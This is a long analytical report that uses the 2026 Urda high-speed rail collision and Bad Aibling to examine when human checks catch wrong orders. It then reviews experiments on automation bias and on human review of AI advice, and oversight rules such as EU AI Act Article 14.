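When protective equipment fails, controllers have to take over at short notice, often without a clear picture of where every train is. Controllers had to do this on 28 October 2026, when the automatic train protection failed on the high-speed line between Madrid and Seville. Twenty-two minutes later, one passenger train ran into the back of another at Urda, in the province of Toledo, killing 69 people. Nobody has reported that an AI adviser was involved, but the collision is useful evidence about human decisions because a controller gave an order, a driver could have questioned it, and very little equipment remained to stop the train if both were wrong.

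### How two trains came to share a block

The line's automatic train protection, LZB, monitors trains continuously. When it fails, trains fall back on lineside signals, which divide the line into stretches called blocks. Bustos (2026), in *Lo inexplicable del accidente de Urda*, explains that a train may then enter a block only after the previous train has left it and the signal has turned green. A simpler system, ASFA, checks whether drivers obey the signals.

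LZB can keep trains apart between lineside signals, so it had allowed more than one train into the same block. When it failed, the trains stopped where they were, with a train run by the private operator Iryo ahead of an AVE, a high-speed train run by the state operator Renfe. Lineside signals protect a train by keeping others out of its block, so they could not protect the Iryo train from the AVE, which was already in the same block.

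AITAT, Spain's accident investigation authority, published a first note the next day. *AITAT details Urda accident in first report* (Bustos, 2026) gives the times of the failure and the impact from that note. *Urda rail investigation reveals third train continued on opposite track* (Sáiz-Pardo, 2026) gives the other times from the investigators' preliminary reconstruction.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
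| 08:31 | LZB fails |
| 08:36 | The control centre in Madrid authorises the AVE to resume |
| 08:43 | First clear sign that the AVE is moving |
| 08:47 | The AVE is averaging 214 km/h |
| 08:51 | The AVE reaches about 236 km/h near kilometre 111 |
| 08:53 | The AVE hits the stationary Iryo at kilometre 118.8, at an estimated 160 to 200 km/h |

The control centre had authorised normal running, contrary to the rules as both Bustos (2026) and Sáiz-Pardo describe them. In *One month since the Urda tragedy*, Bustos reports that the rules required restricted speed because the two trains had apparently stopped in the same block. Sáiz-Pardo reports that the rules required a complete halt to traffic on that section.

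The AVE probably covered more than 20 km before the impact, so its driver could not have seen the other train when setting off. Seeing it later would not have helped much, because a train travelling at 200 km/h needs about 2 km to stop, assuming a two-second reaction and braking at 0.8 metres per second squared.

The control centre may have had a better chance. The Iryo's driver had reported that she could not get her train moving again. At 08:51 the AVE was still nearly 8 km away and, on the same assumptions, needed about 2.8 km to stop. An order to brake given at any time up to just after 08:52 would therefore have prevented the collision. If her report reached the control centre before then, anyone there who connected it with the authorisation given at 08:36 could have had the AVE stopped in time. Investigators will need to establish when the report arrived, who received it and what they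 knew about the AVE's position.

In its note, AITAT attributes the collision to a chain of failures, instructions and actions, and finds that the barriers that should have broken the chain did not operate. AITAT had not ruled out any hypothesis when it published the note, and its investigators had not interviewed the drivers or signallers or analysed the trains' data recorders. AITAT does not assign blame, and expects to publish its final report within a year.

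ABC News reported 74 deaths the day after the collision, but the authorities later settled on 69 and had identified all the victims by 2 November, according to Prokerala's *All 69 victims of Spain's Urda train collision identified* (2026). About 20 of the injured were still in hospital a month after the collision.

### The driver who refused

The LZB failure affected six trains over about 63 km of line. One was another Iryo train, travelling from Seville to Madrid, about 50 km from the collision. The control centre told its driver to proceed at normal speed too, but the driver refused. El Español's *La Agencia de Seguridad Ferroviaria alertó de fallos de comunicación* (2026) summarises the then transport minister's account, in which the driver warned that running could not be "normal" and the control centre agreed.

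At least three conditions made this possible. The driver recognised that normal running was wrong, could answer the control centre before moving, and found someone there willing to change the order. A driver who knows that normal running is forbidden after an LZB failure can reject an order to run normally without knowing where the other trains are, much as a technician can reject a wrong diagnosis without finding the real fault.

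It is not yet known why the AVE's driver accepted a similar order. The two messages may have been worded differently, or one driver may have had more reason to suspect another train ahead. The second driver may also have been more experienced, or may have received the order when the controller had more time to talk. AITAT may be able to test some of these explanations, because it has the log of messages between the control centre and the drivers, and recordings of calls before the crash.

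The contrast between the two drivers proves that at least one driver could detect and reject a bad order that morning, but it does not show how often drivers do so. Even if both had faced the same situation, one refusal out of two would be consistent with a true catch rate anywhere from about 1% to 99%.

A third driver complicates the comparison. An AVE heading for Madrid stopped about 6 km from the collision site at around 08:39 and set off again at about 08:52. It averaged between 34 and 73 km/h, stopped again, and later continued even more slowly. Its driver may have received a more cautious order or slowed down without being told to.

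Knowing the outcome also makes the two decisions look more different than they were. If the stationary Iryo had restarted at 08:40, the AVE might have followed it to Urda without incident, and nobody would have asked why its driver accepted the order. The other driver was right to refuse whether or not there was a train ahead, but the refusal prevented a collision only if there was one.

Drivers should learn to recognise the few orders that break a rule rather than question every order, because overriding correct orders delays trains and takes up the controller's time when it is scarcest. Rule-breaking orders may be harder to recognise if controllers rarely give them (the low-prevalence effect).

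### Human error, staffing and workload

On the day of the collision, ministry sources placed possible human error "at the heart of the investigation", according to González. Renfe stressed that its train had continued as instructed. This drew attention to Adif, the state company that runs the track and the control centre. Sources at Adif thought it was too early to know the cause.

The controller who gave the order has exercised the right not to testify, according to RTVE's *La Comisión de Accidentes Ferroviarios advirtió en 2025 de "carencias sistémicas"* (2026). The public accounts therefore lack the controller's explanation, though the refusal to testify is not evidence of guilt.

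Spanish signallers have complained for years about staff shortages and excessive workload. Bustos argues that the inexplicable part of the accident is the railway's failure to solve problems that staff have raised in public since 2017, not the mistaken order or the LZB failure. He thinks meeting their demands would probably have prevented the collision.

An LZB failure gives a controller more to do. The system supervises every train at once, whereas a controller has to send each driver a formal message. If each message took two minutes to send, confirm and record, six trains would take 12 minutes, not counting calls about trains that will not restart. The authorisation to the AVE came just five minutes after the failure. But establishing whether the controller was overloaded would require the log and the staff roster, and controllers can send a wrong order even in a well-staffed control centre.

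The two explanations are compatible, because an order can be one person's clear mistake and still be more likely with each extra train that person has to handle. British investigators likewise linked the signaller's mistake at Bognor Regis to time pressure and probable fatigue. A transport researcher quoted in *Más allá del error humano* (Arrilucea, 2026) says the latest major accidents have had more than one cause.

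The ministry and the signallers each had an interest in their own version. For the ministry, one person's mistake was a less damaging explanation than years of thin staffing. The signallers were already campaigning for more staff. The minister resigned on 3 November. One union called strikes for 17 and 19 November, and all the rail unions joined the first.

AITAT has committed to examining the signallers' complaints. However, it has only half its planned staff and its offices are in the transport ministry, according to El Español's *Bajo la sombra de Transportes y con la plantilla a la mitad* (2026).

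### What investigators had already warned about

On 25 June 2024, a high-speed train passed a stop signal at Cuenca, on another Spanish high-speed line. elDiario.es' *La comisión de accidentes pidió en 2024 reforzar protocolos ante posibles fallos* (2026) links this incident to a warning from CIAF, which investigated rail accidents before AITAT. CIAF called the barrier provided by controllers "liable to fail" and asked for technical measures to reduce the risk, according to El Español's *La CIAF exigió en 2024 reforzar el sistema y los protocolos* (2026).

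Diario de Navarra's *Expertos ferroviarios avisaron del riesgo de choque por fallo humano* (2026) dates a CIAF warning to 2025 and reports that the commission called a visual check the "only barrier". The commission also found "systemic shortcomings" in communications with trains that year. Diario de Navarra's *La CIAF exigió sin éxito a Adif en julio que revisara los* (2026) reports that the commission asked Adif in July to revise its protocols, without success. The commission had warned that protection against certain collisions depended entirely on people.

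After another fatal high-speed accident at Adamuz earlier in 2026, Spain's railway safety agency had also recommended that trains run on sight in emergencies and that staff make sure blocks were free of other trains. Running on sight means going slowly enough to stop within the distance the driver can see is clear.

These warnings are strong evidence that the authorities knew how much depended on people, but weaker evidence that acting on them would have prevented this collision. At Cuenca, a train passed a signal at danger, whereas at Urda the AVE was already in the same block as the train ahead, with no signal between them. Equipment that stops trains at red signals would not have kept the two trains at Urda apart, although a device that capped the AVE's speed after the LZB failure could have. The recommendation to check that blocks are clear addresses what went wrong more directly, but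 it relies on a person to make the check.

A driver reported that LZB had already been failing near Urda the night before, according to *Death toll rises to 64 in Urda high-speed rail disaster* (Nogués, 2026). If Adif knew, it had time to prepare for another failure, for example by bringing in a second controller for the morning.

### The 40 km/h order

On 1 November, Renfe instructed its drivers not to exceed 40 km/h if LZB fails. It added that permission to resume does not authorise a driver to pass any signal, according to RTVE's *Renfe envía una consigna obligatoria a sus maquinistas para limitar la velocidad* (2026). El Español's *Renfe refuerza la seguridad en el AVE Madrid-Sevilla con un protocolo* (2026) reports that the instruction also required an empty block.

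RTVE described the instruction as mandatory, but El Español's *Renfe aún no ha aplicado las nuevas consignas para los maquinistas* (2026) reported that six days later Renfe had still not applied it and was discussing measures with Adif. Iryo and the drivers' union had meanwhile joined Renfe in asking for the 40 km/h limit.

AITAT then recommended on 7 November that high-speed trains run on sight after such a failure until the railway had revised its protocols, according to laSexta's *La AITAT aboga por implantar la marcha a la vista* (2026).

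Lower speed helps because braking distance rises with the square of speed. With the braking rate and reaction time used above, a train needs about 100 metres to stop from 40 km/h, compared with 2 km from 200 km/h. A driver travelling at 40 km/h who sees a stationary train ahead can usually stop in time. If not, an impact at 40 km/h has one-sixteenth of the energy of one at 160 km/h and one twenty-fifth of the energy of one at 200 km/h.

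The two parts of Renfe's instruction protect against different mistakes. The empty-block rule would have kept the AVE stationary until the Iryo had left, but it works only if someone knows where the trains are. The speed limit still protects a train when control centre staff wrongly believe the block is empty.

The opposition People's Party argued that the new instruction amounted to admitting that the old protocol was wrong. Bustos's account suggests a different problem, because the old rules already required restricted speed when two trains were in the same block. Staff could apply that rule only if they realised that the trains were sharing a block, and the AVE's driver could not see that from 20 km away. The new instruction requires low speed whenever LZB fails, which the driver can tell from the cab. This gives drivers a firmer basis for refusing an order to run normally.

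It is still an instruction that a driver can forget or a controller can contradict. CIAF had asked for technical safeguards, and onboard equipment that limited the train to 40 km/h whenever LZB was lost would be closer to that request. *El Gobierno aprueba un plan para reforzar la seguridad* (Bustos, 2026) describes a government plan that includes "cross-validation" mechanisms, a digital twin (a computer model that mirrors the railway) and better working conditions for traffic staff. A second check on orders could help, but mainly if the second person or program gets train positions from a source other than the first controller.

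The rule causes delays. At 40 km/h, a train would take about 95 minutes to cross the 63 km that lost protection, compared with 19 minutes at 200 km/h, and every train behind it would be delayed too. If LZB fails often, controllers and drivers will be under regular pressure to find exceptions, so the railway also has to make the equipment more reliable.

### Bad Aibling: overruling equipment that was right

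In the collision near Bad Aibling in Bavaria, Germany, a person bypassed working protective equipment, whereas at Urda the equipment had failed before people took over. Two passenger trains collided head-on on a single-track line on 9 February 2016, and 12 people died. The interlocking was correctly keeping a signal at red for one train because the other was approaching. The signaller displayed a substitute signal, which lets a train pass a signal that cannot be cleared normally. The signaller realised the mistake and made an emergency radio call, but it did not reach the drivers in time.

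In the terms used for AI advice, this was a false override, because the person rejected a correct refusal by the machine. Railways need some way to override a refusal, or a single broken signal could block a line all day. But the substitute signal works the same way whether the red signal is faulty or protecting an approaching train, so the signaller has to know which.

The two accidents suggest different weaknesses in a person's final decision. At Urda, a person with authority gave a wrong order after the equipment that could have blocked it was gone. At Bad Aibling, the equipment did block the decision, but the person had the authority to override it. An independent check that no other train was in the way could have helped in both cases, provided that staff could not bypass it with the same action. Giving people more power to override automation would not have helped.

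### What accident reports leave out

Accident reports are a poor guide to how often people catch errors, because they start from cases in which nobody did. Suppose a railway's controllers give 1,000 orders after equipment failures, and 20 are wrong. Drivers question 18 of the wrong orders and follow the other two, and one of those two trains hits a stationary train. Drivers caught 90% of the wrong orders, but an investigator who starts from the collision finds one wrong order and no one who stopped it. The report would look much the same if drivers usually caught only 10% of wrong orders.

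Railways introduce the opposite selection bias when they collect stories of staff who prevented accidents. These stories leave out both the staff who missed the same danger and the wrong orders that did no harm because the line happened to be clear. The Iryo driver's refusal became public only because investigators were examining a fatal collision on the same line. Otherwise, it might have stayed in a message log.

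In some documented cases, a person prevented a collision after protective equipment failed. In one, the British driver mentioned at the start passed a faulty signal but stopped about 75 metres short of a stationary train. This required both an alert driver and a low speed, about 20 mph, from which a train can stop in roughly 70 metres. At 200 km/h, an equally alert driver would have hit the train.

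On 16 May 2011, two Renfe passenger trains nearly collided at Los Gavilanes, near the Madrid end of the same line as Urda, according to CIAF's *Investigación del incidente nº 0023/2011 ocurrido el 16.05.2011* (2012). A near-collision counts in favour of human checking only if there is evidence that somebody noticed the danger and acted, and that equipment or luck did not keep the trains apart.

The evidence from the maintenance accidents at Fort Totten and East Palestine has the same bias, because nobody investigates the thousands of days when alarm desk staff deal with a hot bearing in time. Accident reports are much better at showing how a check can fail, since one well-investigated case is enough to establish that a failure can happen. Urda shows that a fallback procedure can depend on information that a driver does not have, and Bad Aibling shows that an override can defeat a correct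 refusal.

To find out how often people catch wrong orders, a railway has to study ordinary failures as well as accidents. Cedar News' *Radiografía del sistema de seguridad que dejó de funcionar antes del accidente* (2026) reports nearly one LZB failure every two days. This news-site figure needs confirming, but at that rate there would be about 180 failures a year. If each affected six trains, controllers would give more than 1,000 orders to resume. Adif could use the message logs to count the orders that wrongly allowed normal running and the drivers who objected to them before moving. It could also count the drivers who objected to correct orders.

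## What makes a human check effective, and what the rules require

Near Urda, one driver refused an order to run at normal speed because it broke a rule the driver knew, and the control centre accepted the objection. Researchers have tried to describe in general terms when human oversight of AI works. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), catching errors depends on how easy they are to detect, how capable the overseer is and whether the available interventions work. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds motivation, since someone who understands a system and can control it may still not pay attention.

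A dispatcher who reviews an AI's fault diagnoses therefore needs independent information, enough time, competence, authority to reject them without penalty, and feedback on past decisions. The evidence for these conditions is uneven. Experimenters have repeatedly tested ways to make people think before they see the AI's answer, but no trial seems to have tested the freedom to reject that answer. Nearly all the trials below used students, doctors or online workers.

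### Independent information

An AI's explanation is not independent of its answer, because both come from the same data and software. It helps mainly when it gives the person something easy to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five experiments with 731 people, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking took less effort than solving the problem alone. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) uses a similar idea, that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. So "the insulation has failed, as in a similar case in 2020" would probably not help a dispatcher much, because confirming it means reading the old case. "If the insulation has failed, the resistance here will be far below normal" is more useful, because a technician can measure the resistance.

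People can also add independent information by recording their own diagnosis before they see the AI's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) tested this and reports results from 199 online participants. They looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants immediately saw its suggestion and an explanation, in some cases with a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click to ask for the suggestion. The paper calls these three obstacles cognitive forcing functions.

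| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Suggestion behind an obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

The three obstacles more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, but people with no AI still did much better on those questions. The obstacles' effects did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment does not show that answering first works better than waiting. Displaying the AI's confidence made no significant difference.

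Since the overall score hardly changed, the obstacles must have made people less accurate when the AI was right. The averages in the table imply that people were right in about 67% of those cases with an obstacle and 72% without one. If the AI were wrong only 5% of the time, the same rates would produce about 65% right answers overall with an obstacle and 69% without. This is only a rough estimate because the averages are uncertain by a few percentage points, but a measure that makes little overall difference when the AI is often wrong could reduce accuracy when the AI is more reliable.

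A later test found a smaller drawback. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, gave student teachers in China classroom scenarios and AI recommendations, half of them wrong. When the recommendation was wrong, students who answered before seeing it were right 53.5% of the time, compared with 37.3% for those who saw it first. Those who answered first did about as well as students who had no AI. When the recommendation was right, they scored 65.2% and those who saw it first scored 66.2%, a difference that could be due to chance.

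Even a loss of one percentage point matters when the AI is usually right. In 1,000 decisions with an AI that has a 5% error rate, Yan's figures imply about 8 fewer errors when the AI is wrong and 9 or 10 more when it is right. The small loss may not be real, but the experiment does not establish an overall benefit for an AI this accurate.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared the two orders with 70 American physicians diagnosing difficult cases. Physicians who answered before using the AI scored 82%, and those who used it from the start scored 85%, which was not a significant difference. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the part most like a dispatcher's instruction, those who used the AI from the start did 8.9% better.

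One possible reason is that the AI copied the doctors. Physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the AI along with the case. It was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering their answers, but in a sample of these cases, its list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it was not given a doctor's answers. A similar problem could arise with JR East's generative system, which writes its log from radio calls. If a dispatcher says "it's probably the transformer" over the radio, the AI may offer the same guess as its diagnosis, and the dispatcher may take this as confirmation.

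Measures that force people to think can also fail. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and three such measures did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations. The measures were least effective for people who do not enjoy effortful thinking.

### Enough time

Few trials have given reviewers more time without changing anything else. The 30-second wait in Buçinca's experiment is one of the closest examples, and it may have worked because people formed their own idea while they waited. Making people wait did not help in the searches for rare targets that Becker and colleagues discussed, so extra time is probably useful only if people have something to do during it.

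Answering first also takes time. Physicians in Everett's study averaged 688 seconds per case when they answered first and 631 when the AI went first, a difference that could be due to chance. Excluding six participants who had not followed the instructions widened the gap to 92 seconds and made it statistically significant.

Suppose a dispatcher spends an extra 90 seconds on each of 1,000 diagnoses, and this raises the catch rate from 60% to 80%. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, the dispatcher spends 25 extra hours to catch 10 more errors. The time is well spent if a missed error wastes more than two and a half hours, but not if it only sends a technician to the wrong cabinet for 30 minutes. The railway could reduce the delay by having the dispatcher look up the normal readings while the technician is travelling, when nobody is waiting for an instruction.

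### Competence

Experienced people are harder to mislead, but wrong advice still affects them. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave correct ratings 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

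Competence also affects how much harm overrides do. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear images, saw an AI's recommendation and then decided again. Their first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 assessments, and they rejected its recommendation in 104 of these. Only 33 of the 104 final diagnoses were right. Professors were right in 11 of 26, senior residents in 14 of 30 and junior residents in 8 of 48. The AI may also have been wrong in the other 71, so rejecting its advice was not necessarily a mistake, but the junior residents clearly gained little by doing so.

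*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* also suggests that rejecting good advice can be a larger problem than accepting bad advice. Doctors had the right diagnosis among their top three in 57.5% of cases with the AI and 37.2% without it, while the AI alone achieved 77.1%. The AI rarely led doctors to change a right answer to a wrong one, so most of the gap between the assisted doctors and the AI alone probably came from doctors not following correct advice. Training railway dispatchers only to be sceptical could lead them to reject more good advice.

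### Training with deliberate failures

Practising with failures can make people better at catching them, but the benefit seems limited to the kind of failure they practised. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested this with 23 engineering students and a simulated life-support plant like the one described earlier. They warned all the students that the diagnostic aid could fail. During training, half of the students also experienced two of ten faults without an alarm from the aid. After each 20-minute unit, an experimenter told them how well they had detected faults.

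In the test that followed, 80% of the students who had only been warned missed the first fault that came without an alarm, compared with 18% of those who had practised. For the second such fault, the shares were 22% and 18%. The first group apparently learned about as much from one real failure as the others had from training, but most of them missed a fault in the process.

The aid then gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with the opposite training. Students who had seen wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not watch the plant more closely when the aid reported no problem.

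Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey's *Misuse of automation* gives more detail on the 88 students who were less likely to follow a wrong diagnosis if they had already seen one. Among those who worked with the aid longest, students who had seen an early failure opened 97.4% of the readings they needed over the next 20 faults, compared with 92.0% for the others, and did not take significantly longer. Their trust in the aid gradually recovered, but their checking stayed thorough. However, the session lasted only about two hours, and a railway would need the effect to last for months.

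The training in these experiments reduced errors but did not eliminate them. This is compatible with Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The first experiment fits the conclusion about instructions well, since 80% of the students missed a fault soon after being warned that the aid might fail.

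Railway training would therefore have to cover every important kind of failure. For JR East's system, these would include a wrong cause, a misheard voltage, a manual for the wrong equipment and an unsafe or useless next step. Dispatchers who have practised only with wrong causes may still accept a wrong voltage.

### Authority to refuse without penalty

The best railway evidence on penalties is an interview with one of Balfe's signallers, who thought it safer not to overrule the route-setting software because any resulting delay would count against him. The interview shows that blame can discourage a signaller from intervening, but not how many errors go uncorrected as a result.

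A simulator experiment could measure how reviewing rejections affects dispatchers' decisions. Researchers could tell one group that managers will review every rejection and another that managers will review a random sample of all decisions, then give both groups the same mix of right and wrong proposals. The first group would probably reject fewer of both, because a penalty for rejecting advice makes people need to be surer before they object.

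More freedom to refuse would therefore usually lead to more false overrides, as with the dispatcher in the worked example who objected readily. A railway should expect this and not treat every false override as misconduct.

The dispatcher also needs a practical alternative to approving a diagnosis. A dispatcher who has the formal authority to reject one at 3 a.m. but no senior technician to phone may approve it just to keep the repair moving.

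### Feedback and planted errors

Feedback on fault diagnosis is fairly easy to provide because the repair usually reveals the cause. The next day, software could show the dispatcher the AI's diagnosis, the dispatcher's own and the confirmed cause. This would reveal when the dispatcher wrongly overrode the AI, as well as when the dispatcher missed an AI error. Feedback on recovery plans is harder to provide.

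But if the AI is rarely wrong, dispatchers get little feedback on errors. Airports have the same problem because screeners almost never see a real bomb. In a method called threat image projection, software can insert a weapon's image into the X-ray of a real bag and then notify the screener that it was a test. This gives screeners practice and lets managers calculate a catch rate. Becker and colleagues' work on known test targets, mentioned earlier, supports the idea that such tests also make people better at finding rare items.

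A railway could plant wrong diagnoses in a similar way. If 20 dispatchers each saw one a month, the railway would have 240 results a year. If dispatchers truly caught 60% of them, 240 results would typically be enough to estimate that rate to within about 6 percentage points. By comparison, 12 catches in 20 results would be consistent with true rates from 36% to 81%.

Planted errors also make the AI appear wrong more often. If an AI makes 10 errors in 1,000 diagnoses and the railway plants 50 more, the share of wrong diagnoses rises from 1% to nearly 6%. Dispatchers would probably become more alert, which is useful, but the measured catch rate would then apply only while the tests continued. Dispatchers might also reject more correct diagnoses, which the railway would have to count separately because planted errors measure only the catch rate.

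The tests also have to resemble real mistakes. Dispatchers would catch most obviously absurd diagnoses, but that would be little evidence that they would catch a misread voltage that agrees with everything on their screen. If a dispatcher accepts a planted diagnosis in a live test, the software must reveal the test before the instruction reaches a technician. The test would still take up some time during a real failure, so a railway might limit live tests to minor faults and use a simulator for the rest.

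### The same diagnosis with a nominal and a real check

Suppose JR East's AI makes the mistake described earlier. It uses the manual for the wrong transformer model, treats a faulty 10-volt reading as normal, and diagnoses a fault in a cable instead of the transformer.

In a nominal approval, the dispatcher sees the diagnosis, a sensible explanation and a list of next steps. Trains are waiting and the last 40 diagnoses were right, so the dispatcher approves it after a few seconds, and the record shows that a person made the final decision. The technician then spends half an hour testing the cable and finds nothing wrong.

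In a real check, the dispatcher looks up the transformer model and its normal readings while the technician is on the way. When the technician reports 10 volts, the dispatcher writes "voltage wrong, suspect transformer" where the AI cannot read it, and then opens the AI's answer and sees that the two disagree. Before deciding which diagnosis is right, the dispatcher can ask the technician for a second reading at the transformer, which takes two minutes and could rule out one of the explanations. The next day, the dispatcher sees the confirmed cause next to both diagnoses.

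The real check could also have gone wrong. If the AI had been right about the cable, the dispatcher's suspicion would have wasted two minutes. If the dispatcher had insisted on replacing the transformer, it could have wasted hours. Asking for a measurement that could settle the disagreement greatly reduces the time lost to a mistaken override.

### Where an interlock is better than a reviewer

Protection against some hazards in this repair should not depend on the dispatcher noticing anything. Here, "interlock" includes any device or software that blocks a specific unsafe action.

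| Hazard | Better protection | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The signal returns to use with a dangerous fault | A compulsory test of the signal, which the software cannot mark as passed | The test works whichever diagnosis people believed |
| A technician touches a live circuit | A lock that keeps the power off during the work | The dispatcher cannot see the circuit |
| A train runs at full speed after losing its protection | Equipment on the train that limits its speed | The train can detect the loss and respond immediately |
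| The AI uses the wrong manual | An automatic comparison with the equipment register, then the dispatcher | Software can compare model numbers, but the register may be wrong |
| The AI names the wrong component | The dispatcher and technician | No simple rule separates right diagnoses from wrong ones |

An interlock suits hazards that engineers can define exactly and detect reliably, and that have a safe response, such as stopping the train. If the AI made 10 proposals a year that would cause a dangerous movement, a reviewer who catches 80% would let two through every year, while an interlock that fails once in 10,000 demands would let one through every thousand years. No realistic improvement in training or screen design would make the reviewer as reliable as the interlock.

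A reviewer is more useful when the relevant facts are not in any system, for example when a technician reports a smell of burning or a driver has seen someone on the track. Interlocks also have weaknesses. At Fort Totten the protection relied on a faulty track circuit, and at Bad Aibling a signaller could bypass the protection. An interlock that often blocks safe actions encourages staff to find ways around it, as when a British signaller routinely used a level-crossing release.

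### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversight must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely (full text in Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025, *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*). Article 26, as summarised in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to competent, trained staff with sufficient authority.

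These articles cover competence and authority fairly directly. Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to detect anomalies, which implies some access to information, but it does not mention time to check or feedback on past decisions. It requires separate confirmation by two people only for certain biometric identification systems. Even for those systems, it does not require evidence that two people catch more errors than one.

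The word "effectively" could be read as a demand for such evidence. Langer and colleagues describe two ways to test compliance. An auditor could use a checklist that asks, for example, whether the overseer has been trained and whether there is a stop button. Or researchers could have overseers monitor the system for a set time and count how many errors they detect and correct. A railway could pass the checklist even if its dispatchers never catch an error. The experiment measures the overseers' actual performance, but it is expensive, its results may not apply to other workplaces, and it may need repeating when the software or staff change. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for example by testing people when the checklist gives an unclear result.

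Awareness of automation bias is an especially weak test. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites a study of 40 clinicians diagnosing knee injuries from scans, in which automation bias accounted for 45.5% of their errors when they had AI assistance. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the way the Act divides responsibility between providers and the organisations using their systems does not match the causes of the bias. For instance, a provider designs the screen, but the railway decides how many trains each dispatcher handles. They also argue that the bias is hard to prove, because for many decisions nobody can establish the right answer. This problem applies more to recovery plans than to fault diagnosis.

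### How far Article 14 reaches railways

Article 14 does not apply directly to most railway AI. The Act classifies AI as high-risk in two ways, and railways largely fall outside the full requirements of both.

The first covers AI that serves as a safety component of a product already regulated by certain EU laws. One of these laws is the rail interoperability directive, which governs trains and signalling equipment. However, the Act as adopted in 2024 does not apply Article 14 directly to products under this directive and others in its group. Instead, it requires the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes certain new rules under the rail directive. An AI component in signalling equipment may therefore have to meet similar oversight requirements one day, but through rail law.

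The second is a list of high-risk uses. Its entry for critical infrastructure covers safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but not rail traffic. A program that advises a train dispatcher therefore does not fall under Article 14, although one that advises on road traffic safety could. ADA-PMB might not qualify even if the list included railways, because its purpose is to reduce delay and other equipment is supposed to prevent collisions.

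The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the requirements for the listed uses to 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. Neither date makes Article 14 binding on a typical dispatch adviser. A railway can still adopt Article 14's requirements voluntarily, or a buyer can write them into a contract.

### The British plan and JR East's policy

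Britain applies existing safety law to railway AI. The Office of Rail and Road's *Safe AI Innovation Action Plan 2026* (2026) states that the regulator's role is not to regulate AI itself. The plan lists six actions, including a digital safety strategy, updated guidance on how safety law applies to AI, and a report on whether regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials under adapted rules) could help. None of the six requires human review of AI decisions or a test of how well reviewers perform.

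The action most relevant to dispatchers in the Office of Rail and Road's *Regulator sets action plan for safe adoption of AI* (2026) is a strategy promised by the end of September. The regulator does not appear to have published it by early December. The plan indicates that the strategy will treat AI risks like other safety risks and that a companion document will emphasise "effective controls". If a railway's safety case relies on a dispatcher to catch bad advice, an inspector could ask for evidence that dispatchers do so, just as for a brake or an alarm, but the plan leaves open whether inspectors will.

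Network Rail's *Railway sets course for AI on journey to Great British Railways* (2026) announced an industry plan that includes an AI project for recovering train services after disruption. The regulator intends to work with such projects to understand how AI is used and how its risks are managed. The recovery project could include wrong plans in its trials and report how many of the wrong plans, and how many of the good ones, dispatchers reject.

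JR East's AI policy, adopted in April 2026, applies to the whole group. Besides human-in-the-loop mechanisms, it commits the group to safeguards against unexpected behaviour, continuing education about AI's benefits and risks, and reviews of its methods as the technology develops. The policy does not specify who the human should be, how much time they should have or what counts as adequate performance. That is normal for a one-page statement of principles, and JR East may have detailed internal rules.

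| | Applies to a railway's AI adviser | Requires a human reviewer | Requires evidence that reviewers catch errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Usually not directly | Requires that people can oversee and override the system | Oversight must be effective, but there is no set test or minimum catch rate |
| British regulator's plan | Yes, through existing safety law | No | No |
| JR East's AI policy | Yes, within the group | Yes, in general terms | No |

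### Green's critique and the replies

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) is the best-known case against rules of this kind. Green argues that people generally cannot do what such policies expect of them, so the policies give false reassurance. He says this helps governments adopt flawed algorithms and shifts responsibility from the institutions that chose them to the individuals who operate them. He proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that the planned human oversight works, before the public can review and approve the decision.

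Green wrote about government decisions in areas such as criminal justice and welfare, where the right answer is often disputed. Railways have more ways to check a diagnosis and to contain a mistake, including interlocking. But his point about responsibility also applies to railways. A dispatcher who had ten seconds to approve a diagnosis could take the blame for an error caused by the software and the staffing level.

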